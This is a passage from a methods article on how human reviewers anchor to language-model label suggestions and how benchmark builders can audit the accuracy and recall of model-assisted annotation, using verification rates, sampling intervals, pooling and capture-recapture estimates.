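### Suggestions from language models

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports a much larger experiment, with 410 crowdworkers. Its main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people chose from 20 themes for each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw only the text. Three other groups also saw GPT-4's choices, one as a list of suggested tags, one as the same list marked as coming from AI, and one already highlighted on the form.

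| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 of 0.79 comes from the group that saw the plain list. A majority vote didn't remove the effect, because all five people had seen the same suggestions. The control group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. Someone studying why people got vaccinated would draw a different conclusion from each set of labels.

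The experiment doesn't show which set of labels is better, because no expert labelled the excerpts. Agreement among the crowdworkers had been only poor to moderate in a trial, and GPT-4 may have labelled themes that they missed. GPT-4 also matched Meta's Llama model better (F1 0.62) than either model matched the control group. Both models may have been right more often than the control group, or they may have applied the themes in the same way.

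Experts also move towards a model's suggestions. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) had four policy experts assign 20 topics to the paragraphs of four interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels on the screen. GPT-4's precision was 44.0% and its recall 57.7% against the unassisted labels, compared with 71.4% and 79.5% against the assisted labels. Average agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and it rose for every expert and every interview.

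Four experts and four interviews are a small sample. No two experts labelled the same interview without suggestions, so their baseline disagreement is unknown. The direction of the effect is still convincing because it matches the larger experiment and appears in all the comparisons.

### When suggestions help

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They worked with the Global Terrorism Database, whose staff read news reports and record facts about each attack, such as the country, weapon and number of people killed. Trained annotators recorded nine such facts for 212 groups of reports, with or without suggestions from GPT-4o-mini. The suggestions cut annotation time by 25%, and the annotators used about 60% of them. They accepted 92% of the suggested countries but only 40% of the suggested locations,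 a field the prompt defined vaguely.

Annotators who had not seen the suggestions gave the same answer as the model about 55% of the time, roughly as often as human teams agreed with each other. The suggestions therefore seem to have swayed annotators less here than in Choi's study, although the 60% and the 55% come from different measures. Gu and colleagues call the model an effective assistant based on the time it saved and how often people used its answers, but they don't report whether the assisted answers were more accurate. Some of the model's answers would have been dangerous to accept. When tested alone, GPT-4.1 mini gave an answer in 578 of 726 cases where it should have said the information was not available.

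*Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared people who saw no suggestions, a model's label, or its label and explanation. Megagon Labs, the research group that ran the study, reports that the label and explanation together improved accuracy on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but made no significant difference when people judged a text's stance on an issue. Suggestions made people more accurate when the model was right but less accurate when it was wrong, even if they also saw the explanation.

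Whether showing reviewers the model's labels improves their accuracy overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that seeing a label raises a reviewer's accuracy by 10 points when the label is right and lowers it by 30 points when it is wrong. Showing labels would then help only if the model were right more than 75% of the time. If builders send reviewers only the most doubtful labels, and the model is right on half of those, showing the labels would lower accuracy by 10 points, so it would be better to hide them.

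The strongest result in favour of model assistance comes from medicine. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), three doctors and a medical student extracted facts from patients' records. Each handled ten patients alone and ten by correcting the output of MedGemma 3, an openly available Google model. Accuracy was 68% without assistance and 89% with it. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6.

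A typical patient in this study had 279 notes. Someone searching them under time pressure can easily stop too early or miss a mention, while the model gave each value with a supporting quotation from the notes. The model's suggestions helped most with facts spread over several notes. For well-documented facts such as smoking history, people did about as well without them.

### How much time suggestions save

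The table shows how the average or median time changed when people saw suggestions.

| Study | Work | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Sagot | Part-of-speech tags, good tagger | −67% and −78% for the two annotators |
| Neuse and colleagues | Facts from medical records | −62% |
| Choi and colleagues | Topics of interview paragraphs | −57% |
| Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* | Translation errors, per span | −56% |
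| *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) | Emotions in short texts | about −33% |
| Gu and colleagues | Facts about attacks | −25% |
| *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* | Themes in conversations | +22% to +45% |

The crowdworkers in the last row also had to rate the suggestions, which explains some of the extra time. Their task, reading an excerpt and considering 20 themes, also takes about as long with a suggested answer as without one. Suggestions save more time when finding the answer is the slow part, as it is with medical records.

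Less accurate suggestions don't always slow annotators down. Fort and Sagot's annotators worked about as fast with an 81.6% accurate tagger as with a 96.4% accurate one, and only a 66.5% accurate tagger slowed them down significantly. *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency* (2018) tested simulated suggestions that were correct 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the 10% suggestions did not help significantly.

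A large time saving can also be a sign that reviewers aren't checking suggestions carefully. Choi's experts worked 2.3 times as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96.4. That is close to an ordinary reading speed, which leaves little time to consider 20 topics for each paragraph. The average covers only three experts, because the researchers excluded one who was interrupted. One of the three was 18% faster and another was 3.8 times as fast.

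### Are assisted labels better or only closer to the model?

People's labels may move towards the model's because they copied its mistakes, because its labels helped them notice something they had overlooked, or because either answer was acceptable and they went with the model's. Comparing assisted labels with blind ones can't separate these explanations, because the blind labels contain mistakes too.

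An independent reference would settle whether human reviewers correct the model or follow it. Its labels would come from experts who had enough time and saw neither the model's proposals nor the other annotators' answers. Few experiments come close to having such a reference.

| Study | Reference for the assisted labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* | None | Unknown |
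| Choi and colleagues | None | Unknown |
| Gu and colleagues | None | Unknown |
| Fort and Sagot | Treebank labels | Weaker annotator improved, stronger one got worse with a poor tagger |
| Berzak and colleagues | Another student's ranking | Assisted labels somewhat worse |
| Wang and colleagues | The datasets' own labels | Better or no different overall, worse where the model was wrong |
| Neuse and colleagues | One experienced clinician | Assisted labels much better |

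Each of these references has a weakness. The Treebank labels came from people correcting a tagger, so they may themselves be anchored to its output. Fort and Sagot judged their stronger annotator's hand-made tags better than the reference. Berzak's ranking covers only the words on which the versions differed, so it can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. In the medical study, a single clinician produced the reference, which matched the independent raters' answer in 81% of the cases where they agreed with each other.

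Even so, an imperfect reference is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap in the medical result by itself. Model suggestions probably improve labels when annotators working alone would miss a lot and the suggestions are easy to check against the text. They probably make labels worse when annotators are already accurate or when the answer is a matter of interpretation.

### Spans that the model did not propose

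Even an accurate overall comparison would not show how many spans the model had omitted and reviewers had also missed. Fort and Sagot cite work from 2009 reporting that annotators marking names favoured what was already marked and overlooked names that were not. This problem can't arise in the same form with parts of speech, because every word needs a tag.

In an earlier stage of Choi's study, four experts drew up the list of topics. Two started from GPT-4's 22 topics and finished with 12, mostly by merging and deleting. The other two worked without GPT-4's list and finished with 27. All four then agreed on a list of 20, including five that GPT-4 had not covered. One of these was "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts argued firmly for although it appeared in only a small part of the interviews. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, that topic might never have come up.

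The evidence on spans is thinner. In *RealKIE* (2024), a benchmark for extracting information from business documents, annotators could accept or reject a small model's suggestions. Missed labels were the main kind of error in long and complicated documents. No group worked without suggestions, so the misses may have come from the length of the documents rather than the suggestions. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* used a recall-oriented model to mark possible translation errors, and reports the same quality as without assistance and little over-reliance on the suggestions. Such a model leaves fewer errors for people to find by themselves, so anchoring should do least damage in this kind of task.

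None of these experiments separately counts the wrong spans that reviewers left in and the missed spans that they didn't add. Some designs make the second count impossible. In *Automated identification of contextually relevant biomedical entities with grounded LLMs*, the people who wrote six medical articles judged the terms that models had proposed, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't identify terms the models had missed. In Neuse's study, reviewers couldn't see values that the model had missed. That makes the 89% more impressive, but reviewers had little chance of repairing the model's omissions.

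Time records can show whether reviewers searched at all. In the running example, judging 1,050 proposals at 10 seconds each takes 175 minutes, and reading the 500 documents closely takes another 500 minutes. A reviewer who finishes everything in four hours can't have read most of the text closely.

### How to reduce anchoring

The most reliable way to keep reviewers from following the model is to have them label first and show them the model's answer afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which is about inferring characteristics of speakers from what they say, used this order. The model still found labels that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for the Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" This order also lets benchmark builders keep the original labels and count how many changed after people saw the model's answers.

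In *SciPaths* (2026), annotators read a scientific paper and drafted their own account of the earlier work it depended on before consulting a model. The model mainly helped them check their drafts and word their reasons. Drafting first gives up most of the time that using a model would save. Pairs of annotators agreed about equally often with and without a model, which is reassuring, although similar agreement doesn't prove that the answers were equally good.

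Hiding the source of the suggestions does little by itself. Berzak's reviewers were anchored even though they didn't know their labels came from a parser. In the crowdworker experiment, overlap with GPT-4 was high whether or not the list was marked as coming from AI. Hiding the source is more useful when a reviewer chooses between two versions, as in QuanReview, because it can stop her from favouring the human or machine version on principle.

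Making approval harder doesn't stop reviewers from following the model either. Berzak's reviewers had to delete a symbol beside each word to approve its labels, a step meant to keep them from skipping words. The way labels are displayed can also make reviewers more likely to follow them. Among the crowdworkers, full agreement with GPT-4 was most common when its labels were already highlighted.

As a compromise, Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review the labels that several programs agree on and label the rest from scratch. This fits their finding that the agreed labels were about as good as human labels. But language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so it would be wise to have people also label a random sample of the agreed cases from scratch.

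Builders can also measure how closely reviewers check by planting known errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) added false error marks to translations, each covering one or two words that no earlier annotator had marked. It mixed these with the marks of the annotator who had found the most errors, to make the false ones less obvious. If a builder plants 50 false marks and reviewers reject 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. False marks on random words are easier to reject than a model's plausible mistakes, so planted marks should resemble those mistakes.

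The same method works for omissions. A builder can remove 50 correct proposals before the review and count how many the reviewers put back. This will probably overestimate how well reviewers find spans the model missed, because the 50 it found may be easier to spot.

### The running example after review

Suppose the reviewers in the running example keep all 850 correct labels and reject 80% of the 200 wrong ones, leaving 40. They also add 20% of the 150 missed spans, or 30.

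| | Model's proposals | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1,050 | 920 |
| Right | 850 | 880 |
| Wrong | 200 | 40 |
| Missed spans | 150 | 120 |
| Precision | 81.0% | 95.7% |
| Recall | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| F1 | 82.9% | 91.7% |

Both rates are assumptions. The 80% is slightly higher than the rate Fort and Sagot's annotators achieved with the poor tagger. The 20% is far higher than the rate for DocRED, where reviewers added only about 2% of the missing relations, but spans are usually easier to find than relations between pairs of names. At 2%, reviewers would add 3 spans, and recall would be 85.3% instead of 88.0%. Precision would hardly change, at 95.5%.

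Whether these 920 labels are better than blind ones depends on how well an annotator would have done alone. A blind annotator who found 800 of the 1,000 true spans and marked 40 wrong ones would have an F1 of 87.0%, so the reviewed labels would be better even with some of the model's mistakes left in. If she found 950 and still marked 40 wrong ones, her F1 would be 95.5%, and the builder would have saved time but ended up with worse labels.

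## What does a reported verification rate show?

A paper on the running example could truthfully report that people reviewed 100% of the model's labels, that they accepted 84.8% of them, or that 95.7% of the finished labels are correct. Any of these figures could be called the benchmark's "verification rate", but none of them shows that 120 of the 1,000 true spans (12%) are missing.

### Five figures for the same labels

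The table gives five common figures for the reviewed labels. The reviewers rejected 160 of the 200 wrong proposals and added 30 missed spans. The fourth row assumes a second reviewer who is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes.

| Figure | Running example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: proposals that a person looked at | 1,050 of 1,050 (100%) | Errors that the person didn't notice, and missed spans |
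| Acceptance rate: proposals that reviewers kept | 890 of 1,050 (84.8%) | The 40 wrong labels among those kept, and missed spans |
| Audit accuracy: finished labels that are right | 880 of 920 (95.7%) | Missed spans |
| Agreement between two reviewers on the proposals | 986 of 1,050 (93.9%), kappa 0.76 | Errors that both make, and missed spans |
| Agreement between the model and the reviewed labels | F1 of 90.4% | Errors that reviewers took over from the model, and spans that both missed |

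Full coverage catches more wrong labels when two people check each item. For *MGAL*, a set of tasks on long United Nations reports, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two trained annotators check every item and kept only those that both approved. If two reviewers in the running example each let through 20% of the wrong labels independently, 8 of the 200 would get past both, compared with 40 for one reviewer. Real reviewers often miss the same plausible mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

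The acceptance rate depends on both the model's accuracy and the reviewers' strictness. Perfect reviewers would have accepted 81.0% of the proposals, and reviewers who approved everything would have accepted 100%. A higher acceptance rate for a newer model may therefore mean that the model is more accurate or that the reviewers are tired and checking less carefully.

Audit accuracy is closest to what most readers take "verified" to mean. It estimates the precision of the finished labels, as long as the auditors are more careful than the reviewers were.

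Agreement between reviewers measures consistency. In the running example, the 986 matching decisions include 8 wrong labels that both reviewers accepted. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) describe agreement as necessary but not sufficient for good labels, and recommend inspecting the labels as well.

When reviewers start from the model's proposals, agreement between the model and the reviewed labels makes the model look better than it is. The model's recall against the reviewed labels is 890 of 920, or 96.7%, but its true recall is 85.0%. The difference is large because the reviewers found only 30 of the 150 spans the model missed.

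If the same 920 labels came from documents with 2,000 true spans instead of 1,000, all five figures would be the same, but recall would be 44%. Recall has to be measured separately, starting from the text rather than the labels.

### How many labels to check

Auditing every label is expensive, so builders usually check a sample and report the result as a single percentage. A sample gives only an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off it could reasonably be. The Wilson interval works well for rates close to 100%. With *p* as the share of right labels and *n* as the number checked, it is:

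(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The table gives the interval when 98% of the checked labels are right.

| Labels checked | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 89.5–99.6% |
| 200 | 196 | 95.0–99.2% |
| 500 | 490 | 96.4–98.9% |
| 2,000 | 1,960 | 97.3–98.5% |

A random sample can contain no errors even when some of the labels are wrong. If 5.8% of all labels were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05), so a clean sample of 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives roughly the same limit. The LongSocialBench audit found no wrong answers among 100 items, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

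Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and publishing the confidence interval. With a true error rate of 5%, 456 items give a margin of about two percentage points. They warn that this margin is optimistic because the calculation treats items as independent. Labels from the same document often share an error, such as a misread abbreviation, so 500 labels from 20 documents give less information than 500 labels from 500 documents.

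A larger sample can't correct for auditors who overlook errors. The creators of TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations, inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%, with an interval of about 4.4% to 10.1%. Another team later checked the whole dataset and put the error rate at 23.9%. Chance can't explain the difference, which Klie and colleagues present as a reason for larger samples. A random 300 items from data with 23.9% errors would contain about 72 errors, and the creators found about 20. They probably accepted labels that the later team, perhaps with stricter rules, counted as wrong.

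### Which labels to check

The intervals above apply only to random samples. A third study of TACRED estimated an error rate of around 50%, but from a smaller, biased selection. Samples can also be too easy, because an auditor who checks the first 100 documents may be checking the ones the builders used to develop their guidelines.

Revising prompts and testing them on the same sample can also inflate a verification rate. The *User eXperience Perception Insights Dataset (UXPID)* (2025), which contains model-labelled feedback from industrial forums, used 32 discussions chosen to cover a range of products, operating systems and lengths. Three experts judged 20 fields for each discussion before seeing the model's answers, so that those answers would not influence their judgements. After each of three rounds, the team revised its prompts to fix the differences between the model's answers and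 the experts', then tested them on the same 32 discussions. The final agreement therefore shows how well the prompts fit those discussions, and it would probably have been lower on a fresh random sample.

Random samples contain few examples of rare categories. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign topics to segments of American religious radio. Three researchers labelled a random sample of 352 segments using the same instructions. For three of the eight topics, including science and technology, the sample contained fewer than 25 examples of each, and the team gave no score. A topic that appears in 2% of segments would appear about seven times in a sample of 352, and finding 25 examples would take about 1,250 segments.

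Percentage agreement can also be high for an uncommon category that the model labels poorly. On the topic "lifestyle/advice/personal development", GPT-4.1 and the researchers agreed on 84% of segments, but F1 was only 0.46. These figures imply that both applied the label to about 24 segments, only one of them applied it to about 56, and neither applied it to the remaining 270 or so, which account for most of the agreement.

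Builders can solve this by drawing a separate random sample from each category, but they then have to weight the results by category size. In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar (2026) sampled this way from a dataset of pauses in Tamil phone calls, which simple rules had labelled by whether the speaker had finished. He listened to 197 clips without seeing any labels, and the rules matched his judgement on 70.1% of them. They were right about 95.9% of the "finished" pauses but only 44.4% of the "unfinished" ones. Because "unfinished" pauses made up about 71% of the original collection but only about half of the sample, the rules' accuracy across the whole collection was probably closer to 60%. Santhoshkumar discarded the rules' labels and had a model label everything again.

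### How four teams checked their labels

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions with one to six correct answers each. The table compares the checks on MACE with those on TamilEOT, judgeWEL (a dataset of names in Luxembourgish) and the 257 research papers that Dhar and colleagues tagged by topic.

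| Benchmark | What people checked | Reported agreement | Who agreed | Omissions checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judgeWEL | 500 sentences | 82.8%, kappa 0.66 | Two people | Yes, missing names |
| MACE | The collected facts, then random samples | Kappa 0.94 | Two people | Yes, missing answers |
| Tagged research papers | All 257 papers | 84.4%, kappa 0.835 | Two models, before review | Yes, missing tags |
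| TamilEOT | 197 of 18,485 clips | 97.5% | A model and one listener | Not needed, as every pause has a label |

The highest percentage in the table comes from a check that covered about 1% of its data, and the 84.4% comes from a project in which people checked everything. Readers therefore can't use these percentages to rank the four benchmarks.

JudgeWEL has the widest gap between the labels people checked and the labels it contains. *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* describes how a program took labels mainly from links in Luxembourgish Wikipedia, and GPT-5-mini decided which of about 74,700 sentences to keep. Two native speakers also decided which of 500 sentences to keep, settling disagreements by discussion. They approved 182, which went into the test set of 3,051 sentences. Only the model approved the other 94% of the test set.

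GPT-5-mini matched the speakers' final decision on 405 of the 500 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, close to the 0.66 between the speakers themselves. This agreement is a reason to trust that 94%, but the 95 mismatches combine good sentences that the model discarded with bad sentences that it kept, and only the bad sentences it kept put errors in the test set.

The model did worst on rare names. It kept none of the speaker-approved sentences with names in the "miscellaneous" category. Only 13 of the roughly 4,400 labels in the test set are miscellaneous, so missing all of them would lower a system's overall recall by just 0.3 percentage points.

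MACE had much more human checking. Two annotators independently checked whether each entry's facts were right and its list of answers was complete. The review removed 19% of the awards, rivers and other subjects that had passed automatic filtering.

The team then checked 50 random items from each domain, such as awards or rivers. When they found an error, they reviewed all the related entries and drew a new sample, repeating this until a whole round contained no errors, which took two rounds. A domain with a clean sample of 50 could still have an error rate of up to about 6%, although six clean samples together would lower the limit for the whole collection to about 1%.

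Repeating a check until it finds no errors will eventually produce a clean result even if nobody fixes anything. If 2% of labels are wrong, a sample of 50 contains no errors 36% of the time, and at least one of five such samples contains none about 90% of the time. This is a minor concern for MACE, which needed only two rounds and corrected errors in between. Other benchmark builders who use this method should publish the number of errors found in every round.

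Dhar and colleagues state that their agreement figures for the research papers don't measure accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 chose identical sets of tags for 217 papers, and GPT-6 Astra resolved the disagreements on the other 40 before the researchers reviewed all 257. Agreement was easier because a person had already sorted most papers into one of four broad areas, and the two models could choose only from that area's two to seven tags. Kappa doesn't correct for this, since it estimates chance agreement from all the papers together.

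The researchers documented their corrections but didn't report how many they made. The number of tags they removed and added would have shown how accurate the models were and how actively the reviewers searched. The reviewed labels may well be the best of the four sets, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

TamilEOT's 97.5% compares a model with a person more cleanly, because the listener worked blind. The two matched on 192 of 197 clips, which gives an interval of 94.2–98.9%. Only one person listened, so it is unknown how often two people would agree about these pauses.

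Santhoshkumar also corrected three human labels that all seven models he tested had contradicted. He listened to the clips again and agreed with the models. If the 97.5% includes those corrections, as the paper implies, the original agreement was 189 of 197, or 95.9%. The corrections were probably right, but they could only raise the score, and nobody had a reason to recheck clips on which the person and the models had made the same mistake.

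### What benchmark papers usually report

Two large surveys suggest that readers often can't tell which kind of check a paper describes. In one, Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, collected up to November 2022. Of those that used human annotators, 52% reported agreement and only 18% reported an error rate. Most error rates came from a sample, with a median size of 200, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Of the papers that reported agreement, 52% gave the number without interpreting it, and none gave a confidence interval.

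Checks were rarer still for labels that no person had made. Only 16 of 293 such datasets had human validators. Ten of these published an error rate, which ranged from 1.4% to 16.6%, with a median of about 8.6%. These datasets mostly predate labelling by large language models, and many took their labels from websites or existing databases. Still, the rates are high enough that builders shouldn't assume unchecked labels are accurate.

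*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 more recent papers, published between 2018 and 2025. The table shows how often the papers reported some basic details.

| Detail | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the annotators were recruited | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Guidelines released | 34.1% |
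| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers also often left out agreement figures and how disagreements were settled. Reporting was worse when people judged a model's output than when they built a dataset. It improved over the period, but more slowly after 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist for authors.

These percentages come from model labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the papers, and the researchers tested it on 72 tasks that people had labelled. It matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time, and two people matched each other 79.2% of the time. The final labels came from discussion, so they are probably more accurate than one person's first answer and easier for a good model to match. The model matched individual people's labels 74.8% of the time. The researchers therefore present the results as overall patterns, not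 as judgements on particular papers. Whether a paper had released its guidelines was one of the details people disagreed about more, which makes the 34.1% less certain.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on labeling data with language models in computational social science. Many recommended the practice without rigorous validation of the model, and only eight argued against it.

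## How can missed labels be counted?

After review, the running example has 880 correct labels and lacks 120 of the 1,000 true spans. The labels alone can't show how many spans are missing, because documents with many more true spans could have produced the same labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for any pipeline in which people check only what a program selects, however many items they check. To count missed spans, people have to read unlabeled text or make an assumption about how another annotator's misses relate to the benchmark's.

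### Labelling a random sample from scratch

The most direct method is to pick documents at random and have people mark every span without seeing the existing labels. In the running example, 50 documents hold about 100 true spans. If the benchmark has 88 of them, its estimated recall is 88%, with a 95% interval of roughly 80–93%. With 200 documents, the interval narrows to about 84–91%. Both intervals are slightly too narrow, because missed spans tend to cluster in the same documents.

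The time this takes depends on the task. At a minute per document, reading 50 documents takes less than an hour, plus the time to mark the spans. For DocRED, Huang and colleagues report about half an hour per document. The reviewed labels had a recall of only 37% overall, with 42% for the types of relation that are common in Wikidata, the database behind most of the machine's suggestions, and 32% for the others. A blind sample can therefore also show which kinds of label are missed most often, if it contains enough of each.

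Blind annotators miss spans too, which can make the estimated recall too high. Suppose a sample contains 100 spans and the benchmark has 88 of them, so its true recall is 88%. If the annotator finds 90 spans and the benchmark has 84 of those, the estimated recall is 84/90, or 93%. The estimate is too high because some of the same hard cases are missing from both her labels and the benchmark. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by having two experts work separately and then settle their differences. They also added any DocRED relation that both experts had left out, on the assumption that DocRED's existing labels were all correct.

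The method works less well when people disagree about what to mark. On one set of translations, Almaghout and colleagues found that two people hardly agreed even on which passages contained no errors (F1 0.10). Kasner and colleagues found only 51% overlap between the model spans they had judged correct and the human annotators' spans, even when they ignored the category. In such tasks, recall against one person's blind labels largely measures how closely the benchmark's labels match that person's.

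Some benchmark builders use checks that take less work. For *SciDMT* (2024), a collection of scientific papers with datasets, methods and tasks marked, two researchers verified the machine labels in a sample and looked for missing ones. The machine had caught 79.4% of the mentions they identified. Since they could see its labels, they may have overlooked some of the same mentions, so the true figure could be lower. For *FiNERweb* (2025), a multilingual collection of names, a language model checked the labels in 25 texts per language, and by its count about 6% of names were missing. This figure excludes names that both the labelling model and the judge overlooked.

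### Searching the text that has no labels

Lawyers face the same problem when they search a company's files for evidence. Software picks out documents that may be relevant, and people review them. To estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, the lawyers draw a random sample of the unreviewed documents and count the relevant ones. The share of unreviewed documents that are relevant is called elusion.

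*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. In a large set of documents, 2% can be more than the search found in total. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that a stated margin and confidence level only describe the size of the sample. For example, "±5% at a 95% confidence level" means a random sample of 385 documents.

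Benchmark builders can sample sentences in the same way. Suppose the 500 documents contain 14,000 sentences without a label, and 120 of these each contain one missed span. A random sample of 2,400 sentences would include about 21 missed spans, which gives an estimate of 122 missed spans in total and a recall of 88%, with an interval of about 82–92%. A random sample of 385 sentences would include about three, and the recall interval would be 74–96%.

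Reading the sentences takes about as long as reading a blind sample of similar precision. The sentences can come from all 500 documents, so a few badly labelled documents distort the result less, but annotators see each sentence out of context unless they also read the surrounding text.

Rare labels need much larger samples. When a sample of *n* sentences contains no missed spans, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula gives the most that could still be missing, at 95% confidence:

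missing spans ≤ unlabelled sentences × (1 − 0.05^(1/n))

With 385 of 14,000 sentences, the limit is 108 spans. The table shows the effect on a common label and a rare one, both with a true recall of 88%.

| | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| True spans | 1,000 | 100 |
| Spans in the benchmark | 880 | 88 |
| Missed spans | 120 | 12 |
| Chance that 385 sentences contain no missed span | 4% | 72% |
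| Recall that such a sample would guarantee | at least 89% | at least 45% |

For the rare label, the sample would usually contain no missed spans, and the builder could still not rule out that more than half of the spans were missing. Even if the benchmark had missed none, the builder would have to check about 6,300 of the 14,000 sentences to show that recall was at least 95%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that in any audit, ruling out *m* missed items requires people to check a number of unlabelled items roughly proportional to the size of the unlabelled pile divided by *m*.

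Builders can use their reading time better by sampling more heavily where omissions are likely, such as among sentences that a second model has marked, and weighting each result by the number of sentences it represents. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) used this kind of weighting to test a model that judged whether published papers matched earlier predictions. Eight annotators labelled 340 pairs without seeing the model's verdicts, including pairs from the groups that counted as non-matches. The weighted recall was 4.3% (interval 2.6–6.7%). However, the annotators agreed little beyond chance (kappa 0.135), so the low recall may be due as much to their brief instructions as to the model.

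As with audits, builders who use the missed spans in a sample to improve their prompt need a fresh sample to measure recall again.

### Pooling what several systems find

Random samples can't be used to count missed labels when the targets are too rare to turn up in them. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), which describes a test of search engines on COVID-19 research, notes that a random sample small enough for people to judge would be expected to contain no relevant documents. The test was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. TREC's organisers use pooling instead. They merge the top results, say the first 100, from each of several systems into one list and have people judge every document on it. They count all other documents as irrelevant.

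Pooling assumes that the systems together find nearly all the relevant items. This assumption can hold for a long time. According to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), the TREC-8 collection from 1999 still gave fair scores to much newer neural systems. The paper also notes that the usual checks rely on the systems available when the collection was made, so they can miss problems that only a different kind of system would reveal.

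A new system gets no credit for finding something outside the pool, and in a benchmark of spans the find counts as a false positive. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this effect with six families of search systems by removing the documents that only one family had found and treating them as irrelevant. On a collection of COVID-19 papers, this reversed the order of ten pairs of systems. On another collection, where the families found much the same documents, it reversed none. Judging the new finds whenever a system joined removed all 19 reversals in the study. Builders of span benchmarks can do the same by having a person check the spans a new system adds before counting them as wrong.

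*JuICE* (2026) applies pooling to spans. It collects cultural and linguistic mistakes in chatbot answers. An example is a coffee shop as the meeting place in a story set in Bangladesh, where local readers would expect a tea stall. Two native speakers and two models separately marked mistakes in each of 1,050 answers. The speakers then checked each other's spans and the models', and kept the 7,470 that every checker accepted.

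Subtle errors, such as a wrong tone or association, made up 46.5% of what people found, 39.1% of what Gemini 3 Pro found and 24.0% of what GPT-5.1 found, so a pool from the two models alone would have contained a smaller share of subtle errors. When the researchers later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 55% of all the pooled spans but only 46% of those that people had found. Its score on the full pool may be higher because an earlier Gemini model contributed to that pool. The researchers say that the pool is not exhaustive, and their strict acceptance rule probably removed some real errors.

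### Comparing two independent annotators

Capture-recapture estimates how many spans are missing without anyone having to find them all. Biologists use it to count fish by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch is marked. Software engineers have used it since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects inspectors missed.

Suppose one annotator finds 850 true spans, another finds 800, and 720 are in both sets. The second annotator found 720 of the first one's 850 spans, or 84.7%. If he also found 84.7% of all spans, his 800 imply a total of 944:

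estimated total = 850 × 800 / 720 = 944

The true total is 1,000. The estimate is too low because the two annotators miss the same hard cases. If their misses were independent, they would share 680 spans, and the formula would give exactly 1,000. The table adds an invented third pair whose misses overlap even more.

| Pair | Shared spans | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
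|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 680 | 970 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Some shared blind spots | 720 | 930 | 944 | 14 | 70 |
| Many shared blind spots | 790 | 860 | 861 | 1 | 140 |

The more alike two annotators are, the more complete their labels appear. If one reviews the other's labels, keeps them all and adds none, the estimated number of missing spans is zero. The two therefore have to work without seeing each other's labels.

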